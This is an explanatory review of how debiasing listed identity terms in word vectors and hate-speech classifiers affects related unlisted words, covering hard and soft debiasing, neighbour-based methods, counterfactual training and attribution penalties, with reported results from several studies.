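# How debiasing one identity term changes a language model's treatment of related words

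## Background: word vectors, neighbours and what it means to correct a word

Debiasing a language model means changing it, or what goes into it, so that it treats social groups more evenly. Much of this work is done one word at a time. A hate-speech classifier, for example, scores how likely a post is to be hateful. Because social media contain a lot of abuse aimed at Muslims, a classifier trained on such posts can learn to raise its score whenever "muslims" appears, even in a harmless sentence about fasting. Engineers can train the classifier to stop treating the word as evidence of hate. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) did this for a short list of words that included "muslims" and "islam". The classifier's treatment of "islamic" also changed, although that word was not on the list.

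Identity terms are words that name a social group or its members, such as "muslims", "gay" or "women". Those that a debiasing method targets explicitly are its listed words, and the rest are unlisted. An indirect effect is a change in how the model treats an unlisted word that results from correcting a listed one. The natural explanation for the change in how the model treats "islamic" is that the word means nearly the same as the corrected words, so the model stores it in nearly the same way. That may be right, but three claims need separate evidence: that related words change, that their similarity to the corrected words causes the change, and that the change does harm. Weighing that evidence requires some knowledge of how a model represents words.

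### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Each token is a separate entry in the model's vocabulary, so "muslim" and "muslims" start as unrelated entries, even though one is the plural of the other.

For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. Embeddings are useful because words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, since people use them in similar contexts. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word but reads that ongchoi has leaves and is sautéed with garlic and served over rice will guess that it is something like spinach, because "spinach" appears in similar contexts. Linguists in the 1950s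 formulated this idea as the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

The crudest embedding is a list of counts. In text from Wikipedia, "data" appears near "digital" 1,683 times and "computer" appears near it 1,670 times; for "information" the counts are 3,982 and 3,325. That gives two vectors in two dimensions, (1683, 1670) and (3982, 3325). To compare them, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

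$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{v_1w_1+v_2w_2+\dots+v_Nw_N}{\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_N^2}\,\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_N^2}}$$

The result is called the cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Here the top of the fraction is about 12.25 million and the two lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.996. The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the other, but dividing by the lengths removes that difference, so only direction affects the cosine. If we add a third count, for "pie", we can also compare "cherry", which has counts of 442 for "pie", 8 for "data" and 2 for "computer". Its cosine with "information" is 0.018.

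Practical systems learn shorter vectors instead of counting. The word2vec algorithm starts by giving each word a random vector *w* and a second vector *c* for its role as context. It estimates the probability that two words occur together as σ(c·w), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the text contains "apricot jam", the algorithm moves the vector of "apricot" towards the context vector of "jam" by a step proportional to 1 − σ(c·w), so a poor estimate produces a large step. It also moves "apricot" away from the context vectors of randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". The algorithm never compares "muslim" with "islamic" directly, but their vectors end up close together because it moves both towards the vectors of the same context words.

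A word's neighbours are the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. In one widely used set of vectors, the neighbours of "frog" are "frogs", "toad", several Latin names of frogs, and "lizard". Neighbours can be near-synonyms, words of the same kind, or words on the same topic. When vectors are trained with a context window of two words on each side, the neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools. With a window of five, they are "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and other words from the same books. A neighbour of "muslims" might therefore be another word for the same people, the name of a different religious group, or a word that just appears in the same news stories.

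Cosine similarity itself is also open to doubt. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that the cosines between learned embeddings are arbitrary in some simple linear models. They depend on regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers small during training, and for some models they are not unique. The proof covers linear models and extends to deep networks only by analogy, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a cosine of 0.7 shows how close two words are in meaning.

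### Static and contextual vectors

Word2vec gives each word one static vector, so "black" has the same vector in "a black coat" and "black voters". Newer models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, produce contextual vectors. BERT stores a fixed input vector for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It looks up the vectors for the tokens in a sentence and passes them through 12 layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens. By the top layer, "black" has a different vector in every sentence.

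In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors that BERT and two other models of the time produced for the same word in different sentences. These vectors grew less alike towards the upper layers. On average, even the best single fixed vector accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. The word "muslims" therefore has one set of neighbours at the input layer, but its neighbours further up can vary with the sentence.

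The input vectors are still informative. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) follows them through the training of two larger, more recent models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. In Pythia, distances between input vectors came to match human ratings of word similarity within about 10,000 of 142,000 training steps. The fully trained vectors matched ratings of similarity (car and truck) much better than ratings of relatedness (car and road), with correlations of 0.56 and 0.21. For GloVe, an older static method, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. After the early phase, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare nouns and their plurals, so a model does eventually learn the link between singular and plural that the vocabulary leaves out.

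Cosines in the upper layers need more care. Ethayarajh found that contextual vectors occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last, so a cosine of 0.95 between "muslims" and "islamic" would mean little in the last layer. The usual remedies are to subtract the average for random pairs or to rescale each dimension of the vectors. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine in BERT also understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, and neither remedy removes this distortion. Common identity terms such as "women" and "black" may well be more similar to related words than their cosines suggest.

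### Pretraining, fine-tuning and attribution

A model acquires most of its knowledge of words in pretraining. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books, in which a small share of the tokens had been hidden or altered, and it learned to predict the originals. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, to make the right answers more probable. Models that generate text learn in much the same way, by predicting the next token. Models also learn stereotypes from their training text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out that a model trained on many phrases like "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with male pronouns.

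Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, with far less data. To turn BERT into a hate-speech classifier, engineers add a small set of new weights, the classifier head, on top of the network. BERT summarises the whole text in one output vector *h*; the head multiplies it by its weights *W* and converts the result into probabilities, y = softmax(hW). Engineers then train on labelled posts, either freezing the pretrained weights and training only the head, or training the whole network. Even when the whole network is trained, the changes tend to be modest and mostly in the top layers. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that training BERT to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another changed mainly the top layers, while training it to parse grammar changed layers down to about the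 fifth. Vectors for sentences unlike the training data changed less. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) adds that even the higher layers keep a correlation above 0.5 with their original state. None of these tasks was hate-speech detection, so it is reasonable to expect the same pattern there, but these studies don't confirm it.

Attribution is a score for how much one word in a text pushes the model towards its prediction. The simplest way to get it is to delete the word and see what happens. If a classifier gives a post a score of 0.8, and 0.3 once "muslims" is gone, the word accounts for 0.5. A single deletion can mislead, since the effect of a word depends on the words around it. The method that Cai and colleagues used, Sampling and Occlusion, therefore repeats the deletion in many variants of the text, each with some of the surrounding words randomly blanked out, and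 takes the average:

$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,M(x)-M(x\setminus w)\,]$$

Here *M* is the classifier's score, *x* is a variant of the text and *x* \ *w* is that variant without the word. Averaging again over many posts gives the word's typical attribution. A high value for an identity term is a warning sign. A low value shows only that the classifier does not rely on that word, and it may still be wrong about the post.

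### Where a correction can act

The most direct way to correct a word that has a static vector is to change that vector. An engineer can, for instance, remove the part that encodes a stereotype and leave every other vector in the vocabulary unchanged.

Fine-tuning corrects a word by changing the model's weights. One version adds a penalty whenever a listed word has high attribution, and training adjusts the weights to keep the penalty low. Apart from the input vectors, which belong to particular tokens, a model uses the same weights for every word, so correcting one word can affect another. Model editing also corrects a word through the weights, by making a small, targeted change to a trained model.

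Other methods change the training data but not the training procedure. Engineers can add harmless sentences that contain identity terms, typically by putting the terms into templates, or they can reweight existing examples so that some count more than others. Cai and colleagues note that templates often produce meaningless or unrealistic sentences, a problem that reweighting avoids. Both methods still change the model's weights, because the model learns from the altered data.

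Prompting adds an instruction, such as one to avoid stereotypes, to the text that the model processes. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the instruction has an effect only while it remains in that text.

### Two senses in which a neighbour shifts

"The neighbour shifts" can mean that its vector moves or that the model's output changes on texts containing it. The output can change even when no vector moves. Suppose engineers freeze BERT and train only the classifier head to lower the scores of harmless posts about "muslims". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this kind of fine-tuning as ordinary practice in *Speech and Language Processing*. The vectors for "islamic" stay the same at the input and in every layer above it, but the head applies its new weights to every post, so the scores of posts about "islamic" art can change too.

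Training the whole network affects a word's input vector and its contextual vectors differently. Papadimitriou and Prince point out that in most language models a token's input vector receives a training signal only when the token occurs in the current batch of text. A batch that mentions "muslims" but not "islamic" leaves the input vector of "islamic" essentially unchanged, but it changes the shared weights that compute the contextual vectors of "islamic" in later layers. Real training sets usually contain both words, so the input vector of "islamic" also changes, but in response to sentences that contain "islamic". A prompt also leaves input vectors unchanged but can change everything the model computes from them.

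Edits to static vectors can cause the opposite confusion. If an engineer moves only the vector of "muslims", its cosine with "islamic" changes, so lists of neighbours made before and after the edit will differ. Yet "islamic" has not moved, and an existing classifier that uses these vectors will score a post containing only "islamic" the same as before. You cannot tell from a changed cosine which of the two words moved. In the opening case, the evidence is about the model's output. Cai and colleagues tracked the attribution of "islamic" during training, and used cosine similarity to judge which words were close to the corrected ones.

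## 2016 to 2020: corrected word vectors kept their biased neighbours

Researchers first tried to debias static word vectors. Editing one of these vectors leaves the others unchanged, so they are the simplest place to study what happens to a corrected word's neighbours. Most of this work is about gender. Unlike in the "muslims" case, researchers mainly use the identity terms, such as "she" and "man", to define the bias, and they correct supposedly neutral words such as "nurse".

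### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, each scaled to length 1. Adding and subtracting such vectors can complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

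Their remedy starts by finding a direction in the space that represents gender. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives one candidate, but any single pair is noisy. For instance, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. So they took the difference vectors of ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained far more of the variation than any other, and they used it as the gender direction, *g*. A word's gender component is the dot product of its vector with *g*.

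The next step, neutralising, subtracts this component from every word that ought to be neutral and scales what is left back to length 1:

$$w := \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues listed nearly the whole vocabulary as words to neutralise. They collected 218 words that have a gender by dictionary definition and trained a classifier to find more. This gave them 6,449 gendered words out of 3 million words and phrases, and they treated the rest as neutral.

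Neutralising does not quite finish the job. "Babysit" now has no gender component, but it can still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in other ways. Equalising removes the other differences. It averages the two vectors, drops the gender component of the average to get a vector ν, and then places the two words symmetrically on either side of it:

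$$e := \nu \pm \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

After this correction, "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". The correction also removes real differences between the two words, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule.

Neutralising and equalising together make up hard debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a gentler version, soft debiasing, which looks for one linear transformation *T* of the whole space:

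$$\min_T\;\|(TW)^\top(TW)-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(TB)\|_F^2$$

Here *W* contains all the word vectors, *N* contains the vectors of the neutral words, and *B* is the gender direction. The first term penalises any change in the similarity between any two words, so soft debiasing is designed to preserve existing neighbourhoods. The second term penalises any gender component that the neutral words keep. The weight λ, which was 0.2 in the experiments, sets the balance between the two terms.

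Hard debiasing worked well by the measures of the time. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. The corrected vectors gave "physician" instead of "nurse" as the female counterpart of "doctor". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly moved (from 54.5 to 54.1 on one, and unchanged on another). In hindsight, these stable scores were a warning as well as a success, because preserving the similarities between words also preserves which words are neighbours.

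### Indirect bias and a worked example

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarity of two neutral words. In their vectors "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", plausibly because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. They called this indirect bias. (It is not the same as an indirect effect on an unlisted word.) They measured it as

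$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

where *w*⊥ is what remains of *w* without its gender component. β is the share of the two words' similarity that vanishes when gender does.

In a made-up three-dimensional example, let the first coordinate be gender, so that *g* = (1, 0, 0), and let "receptionist" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Both word vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. Neutralising sets the first coordinate to zero and rescales, which gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine is now 0.6, so β = (0.744 − 0.6)/0.744, or about 19%. If an engineer instead neutralises only "receptionist", the cosine drops to 0.48, but "softball" keeps its gender component of 0.6.

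In the real vectors, β between "softball" and "receptionist" was 67%, compared with 38% for "homemaker", 35% for "waitress" and −1% for "pitcher", which is related to softball for reasons other than gender. Before hard debiasing, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the softball–football axis included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". Afterwards they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". The new list was better, although "bookkeeper" had also been in the top five before. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a ground truth for how similar two such words should be, and they evaluated indirect bias only on this example.

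### Biased words still cluster

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether words that had leaned male or female before debiasing could still be identified from the corrected vectors. They examined hard-debiased vectors and GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate that users can drop. They excluded words gendered by definition, such as "mother".

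The first test used a standard clustering algorithm to sort 1,000 words into two groups by position alone. These were the 500 most female-biased and the 500 most male-biased words according to the original vectors. After hard debiasing, the groups still matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. The second test used the 5,000 most biased words. A classifier trained on 1,000 of them predicted the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy. The paper also proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased or female-biased. This measure had a correlation of 0.686 with the original bias.

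| Test | Hard debiasing: before | after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbour bias with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg tested first names with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one set of words lies closer than another to a third set. In the hard-debiased vectors, female names were still significantly closer to family words and male names to career words.

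These tests use the most extreme words in the vocabulary, so the percentages do not describe typical words. The most female-biased words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male-biased included "rookie", "journeyman" and "training_camp". An algorithm could separate many of these by topic, with clothes and bodies on one side and sport on the other. One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' stated aims was to preserve that kind of similarity, keeping fashion words together and football words together. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the remaining similarity is illegitimate.

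The distinction between stereotype and shared topic matters less for the harm that Gonen and Goldberg had in mind. They imagined a program that screens job applications and is never given the word "she", but learns from past decisions to mark down words typical of women's applications. Such a program can use any similarity among those words, and their results show that plenty of it remains after debiasing.

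### Why removing one direction changes so little

Gonen and Goldberg remarked that most pairs of words keep their similarity "almost by definition". A little algebra shows why. If two vectors of length 1 have gender components *a* and *b*, then after neutralising, their cosine becomes

$$\cos'=\frac{\cos-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Gender components are usually small, and the formula multiplies them together or squares them, which makes them smaller still. For 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute component of 0.08. If two words each have that component and a cosine of 0.5, removing the gender direction lowers their cosine to 0.497. With components of 0.2 each, the cosine falls to 0.479. A β of 67%, as for "receptionist" and "softball", normally requires two words with a low original cosine, so that the product *ab* makes up a large part of it. Close neighbours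 are similar along many directions, so removing one of 300 leaves most of their similarity in place.

Gender may also occupy more than one direction. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar, Gonen, Goldberg and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a word's gender bias, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can use more complicated patterns, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They concluded that gender information is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that removing a single, better-chosen direction blocked linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, although the repeated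 removals did better on WEAT.

In June 2026 Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi returned to the PCA method in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removing its components one after another from word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among gender pairs, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first brought direct bias, the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction, close to zero in all three sets. Bias measured by WEAT fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words generally kept fewer of their old neighbours. They found no number of components that was best for every measure and every set of vectors.

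The 93% figure does not conflict with the dozens or hundreds of directions that Ravfogel and colleagues found, because the two describe different things. PCA on a list of gender pairs cannot find more directions than there are pairs, and it captures gender only as the difference between words like "he" and "she". The repeated classifiers were trained on thousands of words that carry a stereotype, like "nurse", and these words share much more than a gender component.

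### Methods that act on the neighbours

If the problem lies in the neighbourhood, one remedy is to move a word away from the neighbours it should not have. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, proposed a method of this kind called RAN-Debias, for repulsion, attraction and neutralisation. For each word, it searches for a new vector *w*′ that minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

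$$F=\tfrac18\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}|\cos(w',n)|+\tfrac68\cdot\frac{|\cos(w',w)-1|}{2}+\tfrac18\cdot|\cos(w',g)|$$

The set *S* contains the neighbours, among the word's 100 nearest, whose β with the word is above 0.05. The first term pushes the word away from the neighbours in *S*. The second, which has by far the largest weight, keeps the word near its original position to preserve its meaning. The third is ordinary neutralisation.

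To measure the result, Kumar and colleagues devised the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE). It calculates the share of each word's 100 nearest neighbours whose β with that word exceeds a threshold, then averages these shares over the vocabulary, giving up to double weight to words that are themselves illicit neighbours of many others. With a threshold of 0.03, GIPE was 0.115 for the original GloVe vectors, 0.069 after hard debiasing and 0.040 after RAN-Debias. Without its repulsion term, RAN-Debias did no better than hard debiasing.

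The neighbours of "nurse" show what was happening:

| Neighbour of "nurse" | Rank in GloVe | after hard debiasing | after RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 25 | 144 | 97 |
| mother | 27 | 71 | 144 |
| housekeeper | 29 | 54 | 152 |
| midwife | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Hard debiasing removed "woman" from the 100 nearest neighbours but left "housekeeper", which has no gender by definition. RAN-Debias removed "housekeeper" but not "midwife".

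GIPE is a weak test of RAN-Debias, however, because it relies on β, which uses the same gender direction that Gonen and Goldberg had found inadequate, and because RAN-Debias minimises similarity to the kind of neighbour that GIPE counts. Better evidence comes from a practical task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor called the nurse because she wanted a vaccine", "she" is the doctor, against the stereotype. A system using the original GloVe vectors scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit stereotypes than on those that did not. Hard debiasing reduced the gap to 15.7 points and RAN-Debias reduced it to 0.4. With RAN-Debias, the score on stereotyped sentences fell from 76.2 to 61.4 and the score on the others rose from 46.0 to 61.8, so the original system had probably relied on stereotypes for some of its correct answers. Performance on a general test of the same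 task barely changed.

Another approach is to widen the list of words that define the bias. In *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) started with eight science words, such as "physics" and "NASA", and eight art words, such as "poetry" and "dance". They added each word's four nearest neighbours, taken from vectors adjusted to reflect similarity of meaning rather than relatedness. This brought in sensible words such as "biophysics" and some odd ones such as "untried", presumably a neighbour of "novel". They derived the correction from the added words alone and tested it on the original ones.

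Lauscher and colleagues' most robust method subtracts each art word from each science word, finds the main direction among all these differences, and removes it from every vector in the vocabulary. On fastText vectors, a clustering algorithm's accuracy at separating the original science and art words dropped from 100% to 62.9%, and a classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50.0%, which is chance. Scores on word-similarity tests did not get worse. So a correction learned from a word's neighbours can work on the word itself. However, they applied the correction to the entire vocabulary, so this result doesn't show a correction spreading by itself.

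The method removed the direction that separates science from art, so the classifier could no longer tell science words from art words. But the association of science with men and art with women, measured by WEAT, fell only from 1.30 to 0.96 and remained significant. Two other methods in the same paper reduced that association almost to zero, yet a classifier still separated science from art perfectly. Lauscher and colleagues noted that erasing such a distinction is not always desirable, because one may want insects and flowers to be equally associated with pleasant words without confusing the two.

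### From vectors to hate-speech detection

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tested whether correcting word vectors also improves a system built on them, using a small language model trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They removed gender from the model's input vectors with Ravfogel and colleagues' method, then checked whether the model represented a sentence about, say, a janitor as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Three rounds of removal strongly reduced the bias and only slightly weakened the model's ability to predict text.

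In the input vectors, a single round of debiasing reduced the female bias of words like "nurse" but increased the average male bias of words like "engineer". In the sentences, it mainly reduced male bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attributed the first result to the model storing femaleness largely in one dimension and maleness across many, but they could not explain the second.

*Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for hate speech. The researchers applied hard and soft debiasing, for gender and for race, to word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors, then trained a classifier on each version with the vectors frozen. One collection of 83,077 tweets recorded each writer's gender and race, so they could see whose harmless posts the classifier wrongly marked as hateful (false positives). Another collection of 44,671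 posts recorded which groups the offensive posts targeted, so they could count the hateful posts the classifier missed.

Soft debiasing of word2vec vectors weakened the association between gendered words and neutral ones, but it strengthened stereotyped analogies, from 0.147 to 0.212 on a scale where 0 means none.

Debiasing had its clearest effect on the classifier that used word2vec vectors, and the effect was harmful. With the original vectors, this classifier was less likely to miss hate against women than hate against men, with a logistic regression coefficient of −0.42. Both kinds of debiasing significantly increased the misses for women, with coefficients of 0.68 for hard debiasing (p = 0.041) and 0.70 for soft (p = 0.042). No other change in missed hate was significant, for women or for Black or Asian targets. With GloVe vectors, for example, the coefficient for women fell from 0.54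 to −0.09 after hard debiasing, but this apparent improvement was not significant. Soft debiasing of fastText raised false positives for women authors, but not significantly (p = 0.07). Overall performance (F1 score) did not change significantly.

With this many comparisons, two p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence. Sun and colleagues also trained a new classifier for every set of vectors, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The direction of the effect is still plausible. Across the models tested on offensive posts, classifiers using vectors with weaker links between identity terms and neutral words had fewer false positives but missed more hate. Sun and colleagues suggest that debiasing also removes context that a classifier needs, particularly when the hate is only implied.

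## 2018 to 2021: hate-speech classifiers and lists of identity terms

A classifier can learn a bias from its training posts even if its word vectors are free of it. From about 2018, researchers therefore tried to correct the classifier itself by changing its training data or training objective. Most started from a list of identity terms, so their results also contain some early evidence about words left off the list.

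### Why "gay" counted as evidence of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that classifiers trained to detect toxic comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", and traced the problem to word counts. The training data was 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

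The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{0.03\times0.096}{0.005}\approx0.58$$

The same calculation gives about 19% for "muslim" and 12% for "white". The classifier correctly learned that "gay" predicted toxicity in its training data, but it misclassified harmless sentences about gay people because the data included too few of them for it to learn that context matters.

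The first remedy was to add harmless text containing the identity terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues took this text from Wikipedia articles and added enough that comments containing each term were no more likely to be toxic than comments overall. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. In total they made 4,620 additions, less than 4% of the data. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen additions.

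To test the models, they put about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". They then compared the false positive rate for each term *t* with the overall rate and added up the differences:

$$\sum_{t}|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t|$$

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while the control model's was 77.72. For one copy of a model, the sum over fifty terms cannot exceed 50, so these totals presumably cover all ten copies of each model. The classifier's general ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed. But more than two thirds of the unevenness remained, and people still had to choose the terms. Dixon and colleagues hoped that later methods could work without a list.

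### An early test on words left off the list

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested whether a correction extends to unlisted words. Their method swaps the identity term in a training comment for another one and penalises the classifier for any difference between its scores for the two versions. They randomly divided 47 single-word terms into 35 for training and 12 held out for testing.

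On harmless comments, swapping one listed term for another originally changed the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.140 on average. The strongest penalty reduced this gap to 0.002 for listed terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for held-out terms. Replacing every listed term with a single placeholder eliminated the gap for listed terms and left it at 0.090 for held-out terms. By this measure, very little of the correction spread to the held-out terms.

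The measure can miss changes that spread to other terms, because it only compares terms with one another. If the toxicity scores of all the held-out terms rose by the same amount, the gap would not change. The word "christian" was held out, and under the strongest penalty the score of "Some people are Christian" rose from 0.04 to 0.14, while the score of "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.14. One sentence is weak evidence, but the model's treatment of an unlisted word seems to have become worse.

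Garg and colleagues also found that the average cosine similarity between identity terms had risen from 0.25 to 0.87, so the classifier represented them almost as one word. This is a problem when the choice of group matters. For example, "That's so gay" stops being an insult if "gay" is replaced with "straight". The corrected model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and in 27 of them the abuse depended on which group the comment named.

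### Penalising a word's attribution

Another approach leaves the comments unchanged and penalises the classifier for relying on the listed words. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, did this for a small network that learned its word vectors from scratch. They computed each identity term's attribution from the sensitivity of the toxicity score to that word, and added the square of the attribution to the training loss. The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to zero, and the toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141.

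The correction also changed the ten nearest neighbours of "gay" from nearly all swear words and insults to mostly unrelated words such as "tweaking" and "heartening". This change was much bigger than the one hard debiasing made to the neighbours of "nurse", but these vectors were learned from toxicity labels alone. Two words were probably neighbours mainly because the network treated them as about equally toxic, so lowering the toxicity of one was bound to separate them.

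In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to BERT, using the Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) score. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) had designed SOC, in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, to fix a flaw in simple deletion. If a review calls a film "not interesting", deleting "interesting" makes the review less negative, so simple deletion marks "interesting" as a negative word, even though the negative meaning comes from the whole phrase. SOC avoids this by averaging the effect of the deletion over many variants of the text, in which a language model has replaced the words around the target with sampled ones. Kennedy and colleagues measured the effect on the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". On film reviews, Jin, Wei and colleagues found that the correlation between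 attributions in BERT and the word weights of a simple linear model was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for simple deletion.

The penalty is the squared SOC score of every listed word in a post, added to the ordinary classification loss *L*′:

$$L=L'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap T}\phi(w)^2$$

Here φ(*w*) is the SOC score of the word *w*, *x* is the post, *T* is the list and α sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the score penalises a word for pushing the prediction in either direction and makes large attributions add disproportionately more to the loss. With α = 0.1, an attribution of 1 adds 0.1 to the loss and an attribution of 2 adds 0.4.

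Deleting the listed words would also bring their attribution to zero, but it would remove information about which group a post is about. The penalty keeps the words in the text. SOC averages over many contexts, so it mainly measures what a word contributes regardless of its surroundings, and the classifier can still learn that "muslims" together with a call for violence is hateful. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why classifiers trained with the penalty detected hate better than those trained with the words deleted.

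They trained a linear classifier on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and picked 25 identity terms from the words with the highest weights. The list included "muslim", "muslims", "islam", "islamic", "allah", "jews", "gay", "black", "women" and the misspelling "democat". Because "islamic" was on the list, this experiment could not have shown the indirect effect on "islamic" that Cai and colleagues found in 2022 with an automatically chosen list.

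### Results on Gab and in the New York Times

Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, and tested on another 1,586. They measured detection by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most hateful posts and flags few others. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed terms. They assumed that none contained hate speech except in quotations, so accuracy on this set is the share of articles the classifier does not flag.

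Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiment with the original code as their starting point. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Gab F1, Kennedy and colleagues | New York Times accuracy | Gab F1, Purohit and colleagues | New York Times accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.91 | 77.79 | 60.14 | 70.48 |
| Listed words removed | 63.44 | 89.78 | 57.84 | 84.35 |
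| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 83.16 | 64.24 | 74.56 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.67 | 90.06 | not run | not run |

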